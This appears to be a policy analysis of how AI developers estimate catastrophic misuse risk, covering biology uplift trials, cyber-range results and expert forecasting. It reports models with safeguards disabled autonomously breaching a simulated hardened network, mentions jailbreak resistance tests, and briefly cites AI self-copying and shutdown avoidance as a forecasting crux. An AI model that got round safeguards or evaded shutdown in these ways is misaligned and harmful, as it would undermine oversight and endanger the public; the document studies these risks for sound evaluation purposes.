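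SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts a developer's good-faith statements if they were reasonable in the circumstances. A regulator therefore has to show that a low estimate was unreasonable or dishonest to penalise it. Under Article 78, a bank supervisor can correct an underestimate without showing either.

### What bank supervisors have that AI regulators lack

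Bank supervisors can compare estimates in a common unit, because a probability of default (PD) means the same thing at every bank and the capital formula converts differences in PD into money. OpenAI's "High" level and an Anthropic threshold have no common unit, so the difference between them can't be calculated.

The nearest candidate for a common unit is Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index*, which measures capability. It gives each model a single number and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, linked by an S-shaped curve. As models become more capable, their scores on a benchmark rise slowly while it is far too hard for them, quickly when it is near their level, and slowly again as they approach 100%. This puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. But Anthropic uses its own version of the index, and so does OpenAI, as the contents of Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026)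 show. Even a shared version would measure only what models can do, while risk also depends on safeguards, on who wants to cause harm and on how much damage they could do.

Supervisors can also sort loans into common exposure classes, such as mortgages and loans to large companies. The top-down studies found these classes imperfect, but every bank has to use them. AI developers each divide up dangers in their own way. Anthropic separates known weapons from novel ones, while OpenAI separates existing routes to harm from new ones. OpenAI's Critical level could therefore include a new way of making a known weapon, which Anthropic might place under its lower threshold.

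Benchmarking requires enough firms to compare. The EBA can compare dozens of banks, but with three developers the median is just the middle company's figure. The EBA's two-standard-deviation test for extreme trading estimates would not work, because none of three figures can be more than 1.73 sample standard deviations from the median, even if two are identical and the third is a thousand times lower.

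Finally, banks observe defaults every year, so supervisors can compare them with the banks' forecasts. If a developer puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and the true chance is 1%, there is still a 90% chance that ten years will pass without one. Incident reports will give regulators a record of less serious events, but regulators can use it to check the estimate only if they know how often such events lead to a catastrophe.

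## Why studies of AI uplift give different answers

A developer's judgment about a dangerous capability often depends on how much uplift the model provides. Researchers measure uplift by giving one group of people an AI model and another group ordinary tools, then comparing how often each group succeeds. Some studies of biological tasks have found no detectable benefit, and others have found a large one. The results differ partly because researchers tested different models, and partly because they designed their studies and calculated uplift differently.

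### A difference or a ratio

Researchers can subtract the success rate without AI from the rate with it, or divide one by the other. The two measures can rank the same models differently:

| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 3% | 2 points | 3.0 |
| Model B | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 1.5 |

Model A has the higher ratio, but if 1,000 people attempted each task, it would add 20 successes and Model B would add 200. The highest possible ratio also depends on the task's success rate without AI. If that rate is 40%, no model can multiply it by more than 2.5.

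In real data too, AI uplift can be larger on one task when measured as a ratio and larger on another when measured as a difference. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested people with little experience of biology on eight sets of written and coding problems. On a virology test, average scores were 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. On one coding task, they were 16.7% and 77.8%. The ratio is higher for the virology test (5.4 against 4.7), but the difference is much larger for the coding task (61 percentage points against 23).

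Some studies report an odds ratio instead. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. Zhang and colleagues' main result is that people with AI were "4.16× more accurate", but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%, which is roughly 3.4 times as high. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of success rates when success is rare, but the difference grows as success becomes more common.

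*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support, and because safety researchers and workplace performance researchers use it for different questions.

### What the trials found

The early trials used written plans. In 2024, OpenAI ran a trial with 100 participants, comparing people who had GPT-4 and the internet with people who had only the internet. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), GPT-4 improved the accuracy of their answers about creating a biological threat only mildly, and not by a statistically significant amount. In the same year, the research organisation RAND asked red teams, which play the part of attackers, to plan an attack with or without a language model, and found no significant difference in how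 viable the plans were.

A year later, by contrast, Anthropic reported that its trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift for novices on tasks related to acquiring a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues write that this contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety level. They also note that some earlier uplift studies included only 8 to 10 people.

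By then, models were doing very well on written tests. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). It was unclear whether this would help a beginner in a laboratory. The non-profit organisation Active Site tested the question with a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Participants attempted five practical tasks that together stand in for the process of producing a virus. The trial used many of the same models as Zhang and colleagues' study, but the results were very different:

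| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 biology novices, some with experience of testing AI models | 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates |
| Comparison group | Internet without AI | Internet without AI |
| Tasks | Written questions and coding | Practical laboratory work |
| Time | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
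| Safeguards | On | Safety classifiers off |
| Main outcome | Correct answers | Completion of three core tasks |
| Success without AI | About 5% | 6.6% |
| Success with AI | About 17% | 5.2% |
| Ratio | About 3.4 | 0.79 |

The laboratory ratio of 0.79 is based on very few successes, 4 among 77 people with AI and 5 among 76 without it. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio to 1.18. Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants based on expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the low rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would be a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 experts and experienced forecasters, who had also been too optimistic about the participants,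 predicting 12% and 27%.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A developer that requires positive evidence of danger could report no significant uplift from this result, while one that wants to rule danger out would have to allow for AI making success about 2.6 times as likely.

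The AI group may have done poorly because it lacked practical skill or because the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined conversations and notebooks from a DNA assembly task. Of the 60 people with AI who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen the right ones. But many of them had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 people succeeded. The success rate at the practical stage could therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56).

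If correct advice had brought all 60 people to the practical stage and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who found the right materials despite poor advice may also have been more careful in the laboratory. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so the trial is weak evidence about current models.

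Trials of this kind will often be out of date by the time they appear. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* observes that long, rigorous studies do not fit commercial release schedules, and recommends running a new one about every six months to check whether quicker tests are still a good guide.

### Design choices that change the result

Hong and colleagues' trial and Zhang and colleagues' study differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't show how much each design choice matters. Results within the studies give some idea of the direction of these effects.

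**Participants' skill.** People with some training can ask better questions and notice wrong answers, so AI may help them more than it helps beginners. But they also succeed more often without AI, which limits the ratio of their success rate with AI to their rate without it. Suppose AI raises success from 1% to 2% for beginners and from 20% to 35% for graduates. Graduates gain 15 percentage points and beginners gain 1, but the ratio is 1.75 for graduates and 2 for beginners. Hong and colleagues found no clear evidence that the effect of AI varied with participants' biology experience, but they could examine this for only one task, and nearly all of their participants were beginners.

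Who should take part in an uplift study depends on the threat being assessed. Beginners suit a threshold about people with basic technical training, such as Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, but they are a poor choice for its threshold for novel weapons, which concerns a well-funded team. GovAI recommends piloting studies of experts now, because they will be much harder to run than studies of beginners.

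AI will appear more useful when the comparison group has fewer resources. In Hong and colleagues' trial, both groups could read discussion forums but could not post questions, send messages or ask anyone for technical help. A real beginner might know someone who can help. If AI partly replaces that help, the trial will overstate what AI adds for beginners who have it, though the restriction is defensible if the trial is meant to represent someone working alone.

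Giving both groups a useful resource can have the opposite effect. For one virology problem, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the scientific paper describing the underlying method. The average score was 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it, whereas AI gave an advantage on each of the other seven problem sets. Zhang and colleagues think the paper turned a search for information into a reading exercise, although an error in the instructions and some refusals by the models may have contributed. Providing the paper is reasonable in a study of whether people can follow a method, but it hides any help AI gives in finding one.

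Giving participants more time can increase or reduce uplift. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average, so a shorter trial might have shown a larger gap on that task. In Zhang and colleagues' study, scores with AI kept rising on most of the tests while scores without it barely changed, so a shorter study would have shown less uplift. A short time limit is defensible for a threat that requires speed, but a patient attacker could have months. Both studies recorded progress throughout, which lets readers see how much the result depends on when the study stopped.

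**Safeguards.** Removing a model's safeguards should raise uplift, or leave it unchanged if the safeguards weren't working. Removing them is the right choice for measuring what a model can do, especially if attackers might get around them or steal the model. A study of the risk from the public version should leave them on. A developer that compares its own result with safeguards to a rival's result without them will make its own model look safer than it is.

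Zhang and colleagues left safeguards on and reported that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. This suggests that the safeguards were weak, but participants who didn't mention difficulty may still have had some, or may have asked questions that the safeguards weren't meant to block.

Measured uplift depends partly on how well people use the AI. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training in using language models. Even so, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. More use did not predict success, however, so encouraging people to use AI more might not have been enough.

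Scores on the virology test suggest how much can be lost:

| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| Novices without AI | 5.1% |
| Expert virologists without AI | 22.2% |
| Novices with AI | 27.7% |
| Leading model alone, in an earlier study | 43.8% |

The novices with AI scored higher than the experts but well below the leading model working alone. Zhang and colleagues found that models alone outscored novices with AI on most of the tests that had data for both. The main exception was a set of short-answer questions, on which novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model scored 21.1%.

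Training participants tends to raise uplift. Most of the people interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting these studies, thought that participants should have training or experience if the aim is to find the most a model can do. Untrained participants are defensible in a study of how ordinary people use AI today, but their results are weak evidence that a model can't provide dangerous help, because an attacker has good reason to practise.

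Results also depend on how many models participants can use. Zhang and colleagues let people check one model's answer against another's, which is realistic for an attacker and probably increases uplift. But a developer can't tell from such a study how much of the result is due to its own model, so its internal trials usually test only that model.

Studies that score written answers usually report higher uplift than studies that test practical work, because a model can write a good answer itself but can't handle equipment. Written answers are also much quicker to collect. A written test is defensible as a warning sign, or for a threat in which planning is the main obstacle. A practical test is better for finding out whether people can carry out a plan.

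*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) describes serious ethical limits on live trials of AI uplift, so researchers use harmless tasks and have to show that these resemble the dangerous ones. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and separated the process into individual tasks. Their participants did not have to obtain materials or complete the whole process, so the trial could not measure AI's effect on either.

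Even in studies of practical work, the answer depends on which outcome is measured. In the study by Hong and colleagues, people with AI completed the three core tasks slightly less often than people without it, but had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Final success is closer to actual harm. Intermediate steps provide more data and could give an earlier warning, but they don't show that someone who gets further will eventually finish.

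*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, goes further and argues against formal significance tests. It recommends describing in detail how AI changes people's work, partly because regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer from these studies. But developers do make yes-or-no decisions about thresholds, and a description alone would leave them more room to choose the interpretation they prefer.

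A study could arrive at a low uplift estimate through several of these choices, each reasonable on its own, much as a bank can lower its PD through a series of defensible choices. Recording the choices in advance limits this. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial began, and changed one task's success threshold before they knew which participants had used AI. These precautions matter because one of their funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, which advised on the design but did not control it.

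### Testing the same model

AI developers came closest to a shared-borrower exercise in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* lists the tested models as OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards for the tests.

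Each company used its own tests, just as banks use their own models to assess borrowers they share. According to VentureBeat, both found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were better at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). General chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse. Because the companies agreed, the finding is less likely to come from one company's method or from a wish to make a rival look bad. But it concerns how models behave when someone tries to misuse them, not how much they increase anyone's ability to cause harm.

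A government can run the same test on models from several developers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. One range, called The Last Ones, represents a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish the range, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

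One organisation tests every model, so differences in strictness between companies can't explain the ranking. The tester's method can still favour one model. Scores on The Last Ones kept rising as AISI let models process more text, so a low limit on text could understate the ability of a model that makes slow but steady progress.

### The Zero Energy test

In December 2026, AISI published results from its hardest range, Zero Energy. It had spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design. The simulated company followed many good security practices, and AISI had not planted any way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports these results for OpenAI's models:

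| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the models worked without human help, and that they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not previously seen in its cyber ranges. But AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what the public versions would do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

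The absence of defenders may matter most, because half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took at least 15.4 hours, which would give an alert security team time to notice something and respond. The model succeeded in all twelve runs, so it would probably succeed on this network at least 78% of the time, but results from one network are weak evidence of how it would do on other companies' networks.

OpenAI had already rated both models "Critical" for cybersecurity. It reached this conclusion about GPT-6 Astra by September 2026, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*. A model can meet OpenAI's definition in either of two ways:

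- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

AISI said its results supported the rating. The results fit the definition's criterion of new attack strategies fairly well, because the models found their own way through a hardened network. They are weaker evidence about many real-world critical systems, because AISI used a single simulated company.

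Another outside tester used real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges at four levels of difficulty:

| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both organisations found GPT-6 Astra much more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, but they disagree about the size of the gap. Success rose from 0% to 100% on Zero Energy and by 22 points on Irregular's hard challenges, and neither model solved an elite challenge. A developer could make the same advance look enormous or moderate by choosing which test to report.

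AISI doesn't sell the models, so its agreement with OpenAI suggests that OpenAI did not understate their cyber capabilities. But a high rating is easier to confirm than a low one, because a tester only has to see the model succeed. If OpenAI had rated a model below Critical and AISI had failed to break into the network with it, both might have failed to get the model's best performance.

AISI expects to test other developers' models. If those models also succeed every time, success rates on Zero Energy will no longer distinguish the models, though their time and cost may still differ.

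### From a test result to harm

Two developers can agree on a test result and still disagree about what would happen outside the test. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far biosecurity tests are from an estimate of actual risk. GovAI says researchers don't yet know whether even practical trials overstate or understate real effects. Trial participants have a ready-made laboratory, which makes their work easier than an attacker's, but an attacker may have more time, more motivation and better models.

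A shared test can also mislead every developer in the same way. If they all rely on written questions, they may agree that a model is dangerous when practical obstacles would stop most users. They may also agree that a model is safe because they tested it only with beginners, when it would greatly help a trained team.

The remaining disagreement is often about how many people would attempt a dangerous task. Suppose two developers accept that a model raises a beginner's chance of completing such a task from 1% to 3%. One thinks hardly anyone would try, and the other expects many attempts once people hear that AI can help. Another laboratory trial would not settle this, because its participants have all agreed to make the attempt.

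## Disagreement over likelihood and severity without outcomes

Developers who agree about uplift can still disagree about the number of attempts and the harm a successful one would do. Like a bank with a low-default portfolio, they have too few outcomes to test their estimates against, but they can break each estimate into factors and see which ones they disagree about.

### Dividing the gap between factors

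A simple risk model for misuse multiplies three numbers:

expected deaths a year = attempts a year × added chance of success × deaths per success

The added chance of success is uplift measured as a difference. Suppose Developers A and B assess the same kind of attack:

| | Attempts a year | Added chance of success | Deaths per success | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 10 | 1 percentage point | 1,000 | 100 |
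| Developer B | 2 | 0.1 percentage points | 500 | 1 |
| A divided by B | 5 | 10 | 2 | 100 |
| Logarithm of that ratio | 1.609 | 2.303 | 0.693 | 4.605 |
| Share of the gap | 35% | 50% | 15% | 100% |

The ratios multiply to give the whole gap, so their logarithms add up to its logarithm. Each factor's share is therefore the same whatever order we replace the factors in, unlike in the splits of banks' charges and risk weights, which were in percentage points.

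The developers can use the shares to decide where to look. Half of the gap comes from the added chance of success, which another trial might settle. But the shares don't establish which developer is right, and A could be the one in error. They also don't establish whether B has been lenient. B may have taken its 0.1 points from a sound trial with beginners, or it may have run several trials and used the lowest result. The gap on each factor, like the total gap, can mix method and leniency, so the 15% from severity could be all leniency and the 50% from success all method.

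Comparing factors can reveal disagreements that cancel out in the total. A third developer that expects 100 attempts, 0.1 points of added success and 1,000 deaths arrives at the same total as A, 100 expected deaths, but it expects many weak attackers instead of a few capable ones. That difference might call for different safeguards.

Multiplying averages can mislead when the factors are related. Suppose nine of A's ten attackers would each kill 100 people if they succeeded, and the tenth would kill 9,100, for an average of 1,000. If AI raises the chance of success for only the nine, by 1.11 percentage points each, the average increase is still 1 point, so the model still gives 100 expected deaths when the correct figure is 10.

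### Risk models built on expert judgment

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply this approach to cyberattacks. The project, led from the research organisation SaferAI, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model has four factors: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker per year, the chance of success, and the damage in dollars. The procedure has four main steps:

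1. Estimate each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, using incident data and expert review.
2. Choose benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty that test a model's hacking skills.
3. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had a model that could solve a given task and every easier one.
4. Draw random values from the experts' ranges, taking all the factors from one expert at a time, and multiply them. Repeating this many times gives a range for the total.

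An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), linked a single benchmark to a single factor. The field is still small. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, describes only two main methods, this one and another for setting risk thresholds.

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The study used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. For each factor, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. Assessing a single kind of attack required about 50 of these judgments from each expert, so the nine covered only ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight kinds, the researchers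 used a language model to simulate five invented experts.

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. The gap between quantities and probabilities may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no such limit. Even so, better measurements of attackers' success would not help with the factors these experts disagreed about most.

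The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. When multiplied together, these differences could make the human estimate of the rise in risk more than ten times the simulated one. A developer that used simulated experts to save time might therefore get a much lower risk estimate, even though the choice looks neutral.

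The width of an expert's range matters as well as the best guess. For quantities, Murray and colleagues use a distribution with this average:

average = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

If an expert's best guess for the damage is $10 million and their range runs from $1 million to $100 million, the average is $23.5 million. If a second expert has the same best guess but a range from $5 million to $20 million, the average is $10.8 million. The second expert expects less than half as much damage only because they are more confident. In two of the nine models, expected harm even fell when attackers used the AI of late 2025. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to simulated experts who gave narrower ranges than the baseline, and partly to their view that AI tools could hinder attackers. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

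*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives ranges for a different threat, an epidemic started by one person or a very small group. Its six-parameter model compares today's risk with the risk in a future where AI enables another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps attackers plan. The model assumes no new safeguards. Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate forecasts, reviewed the analysis and gave their own figures. The table shows central estimates with 90% ranges.

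| | Without the new AI capabilities | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

Righetti's ranges for deaths each span a factor of about 250, whereas AI raises the central estimate by a factor of seven. The relative increase may still be easier to estimate than the number of deaths. Righetti's model uses the same values with and without AI for the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic and for the number of deaths that would follow, so an error in either changes both totals by the same proportion. Two developers could therefore agree that an AI model multiplies the risk by seven while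 their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 100.

The reviewers' figures are close to Righetti's, though the reviewers may have anchored on the analysis they were given. Even a difference this small could change a decision. Righetti equates 12,000 additional deaths a year with about $100 billion, the level of harm that OpenAI's framework treats as severe. At the same rate, the reviewers' 6,000 additional deaths come to about $50 billion, which is below that level.

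### Forecasts that depend on what AI can do

People can also forecast the total directly, without a model. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute. The question was how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028, and how the answer would change if AI reached certain capabilities. The institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives these medians for the experts:

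| Condition | Chance of an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Anyone can check whether the condition for the 1.5% estimate has been met, but not yet whether the estimate is right. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

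Going by what they had said, the experts should then have raised their forecasts towards 1.5%. But in Parry and colleagues' later survey about the laboratory trial, the median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%. The two surveys had different samples and slightly different definitions, and the later group may have expected better safeguards. Still, people may be poor at predicting how an event will change their beliefs.

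The middle half of the forecasts in the later survey ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Three months later, 65 of the participants saw the trial's disappointing results for AI, along with each other's forecasts. Their median fell to 0.2% and the range narrowed considerably, although 30 of them left their forecast unchanged. Some of the convergence may have come from participants deferring to the group rather than responding to the trial.

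Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the risk if a future trial found that AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed. The median forecast rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, a factor of about 2.3. If all the risk came from beginners, the forecast should have risen fivefold. The forecasters answered as if beginners accounted for about a third of the risk, which is plausible because the definition also covered trained attackers and laboratory accidents.

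### Pairing sceptics with worried experts

Disagreements can be much wider when the harm has no precedent. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics in April and May 2023. The two groups disagreed about the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would never recover. The worried participants were specialists recommended by the study's funder and the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters.

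The participants read, debated and made forecasts for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

| | Worried group | Sceptics | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 25% | 0.10% | 24.9 points | 250 |
| After | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 points | 167 |

The difference between the two groups' forecasts fell by a fifth, but by only 7% on a log scale. Debate may not have caused all of that change. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap well, because each group could summarise the other's arguments.

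Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's forecasts. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of one sceptic and one worried participant, the answer was expected to narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5%.

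An informative question can close little of the gap between two people's risk estimates when most of their disagreement is about other things. In a simple example, a worried person puts the risk at 25%, gives a "yes" a 40% chance, and would move to 28% after a yes or 23% after a no. A sceptic puts the risk at 1%, gives a yes a 10% chance, and would move to 4.6% or 0.6%. The gap between them would shrink from 24 points to 23.4 after a yes, or to 22.4 after a no.

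Answering several questions might close more of the gap, but the two groups wanted different evidence. The worried participants' best questions were mostly about whether researchers could make AI follow human intentions. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They also gave similar chances of AI causing extinction or another very bad outcome within the next thousand years, 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. But the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

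Their starting assumptions differed too. Sceptics tended to start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinctions that often followed when a more intelligent species, such as humans, arrived somewhere new.

This disagreement arose without anyone having to defend a product, so even a hundredfold gap between two developers' estimates is not in itself evidence of leniency. However, the project recruited people because they disagreed, so its gap is wider than we should expect between two randomly chosen experts. Rosenberg and colleagues also do not rule out that motives other than accuracy influenced the participants. For both groups, one highly informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds.

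### Weighting experts by their accuracy

When nobody can score the answer to a question, an alternative is to score the experts on other questions. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, explain a method for this that Roger Cooke developed, known as the classical model. Experts answer the target questions, which the study is about, and also calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each, an expert gives a median and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. The weight of expert i is then:

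weightᵢ ∝ accuracyᵢ × informationᵢ, or zero if accuracyᵢ is below a cutoff

The accuracy score is a p-value, the probability that an expert with sound ranges would do at least this badly by chance. With ten questions, such an expert should miss about one. The probability of missing three or more is 7%, and of missing five or more 0.2%. The information score is higher for narrower ranges. It usually varies between experts by a factor of about three, while accuracy varies by several orders of magnitude, so an expert can't make up for poor accuracy by giving narrow ranges.

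One study used the method to estimate the damage that invasive species had caused in the Great Lakes. Nine experts answered 13 calibration questions, and only two of the experts received any weight, 65% and 35%. The expert who gave the narrowest ranges on the target questions had the lowest accuracy and received no weight. The weighted combination had an accuracy score of 0.93, compared with 0.04 when all nine experts were weighted equally.

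Across 33 studies with about 320 experts, only 87 experts had an accuracy score above 0.05. In 26 of the studies, weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally when researchers calculated the weights from some calibration questions and tested them on the others. But researchers had observed the answers to the target questions in none of the 33 studies, and in only 2 of 45 earlier ones. These 33 studies therefore show that skill carries over between calibration questions, but not that it carries over to the target questions.

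Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, describe a long dispute over weighting experts by their answers to calibration questions. Bolger and Rowe argue that these questions mainly test how well people express probabilities, so someone who knows little about the subject but is good at giving ranges could outweigh a specialist. Cooke replies that the weights are meant to reward this skill, and that there is no reason to think people lose it on the target questions.

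Cooke's reply is more convincing when the two sets of questions resemble each other. For AI misuse, organisers could ask experts to predict next year's benchmark scores or the result of a laboratory trial. Accurate predictions would be a reason to trust an expert's range for how much AI adds to an attack's chance of success, but a weaker reason to trust their estimate of how many people will attempt one. Colson and Cooke accept that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour. Rae and Alexander conclude that all forms of expertise are weakest where data are scarce and causes poorly understood.

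The survey by Parry and colleagues offers a rough test, although it used a different scoring rule. They picked out the 15 people, mostly superforecasters, who had done best on 12 questions with known answers. Before seeing the results, this group had a median outbreak forecast of 0.18%, against 0.3% for everyone. Its members disagreed about this risk, which couldn't be checked, nearly as much as the others did. The middle half of their forecasts ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of more than 70.

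Cooke's method also gives limited protection against leniency. Its scoring rule rewards honest answers to the calibration questions. An expert who works for a developer could answer those honestly, earn a high weight and then understate the risk being assessed, and nobody may ever be able to score that estimate.

### What evidence could settle

The added chance of success is the easiest factor to study. If Developers A and B agreed to use the result of one trial, their estimates would differ by a factor of 10 instead of 100, whatever the result was. They would first have to agree that the participants and tasks resembled those in real attacks.

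The number of attempts is harder to settle, mainly because attackers hide. If the authorities detected every attempt, one year would usually be enough to choose between A's 10 and B's 2. The chance of seeing four or fewer would be about 3% if A were right, and the chance of seeing five or more would be about 5% if B were right. But if the authorities detect two attempts, that fits B's estimate if they catch every attempt and A's if they catch one in five. The developers would therefore need separate evidence about detection, perhaps from investigations or exercises.

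Past attacks are also an uncertain guide. Goodwin and Wright, in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, point out that forecasts are more reliable when there are many similar past events, but that these records mislead when the underlying conditions change. A developer could count all terrorist attacks, few of which are relevant, or only biological attacks, which are very rare. Neither record covers a period when attackers had today's AI.

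Disagreement about average severity can depend on how often a few extreme events occur. If most successful attacks kill 100 people and the rest kill 100,000, the average is about 1,000 deaths (A's figure) when the extreme attacks are 0.9% of the total, and about 500 (B's figure) when they are 0.4%. Reliably distinguishing these two percentages would take data from more than a thousand successful attacks. Evidence about hospitals, vaccines or how a disease spreads could narrow the range sooner, but the developers would still need to judge how likely the extreme case is.

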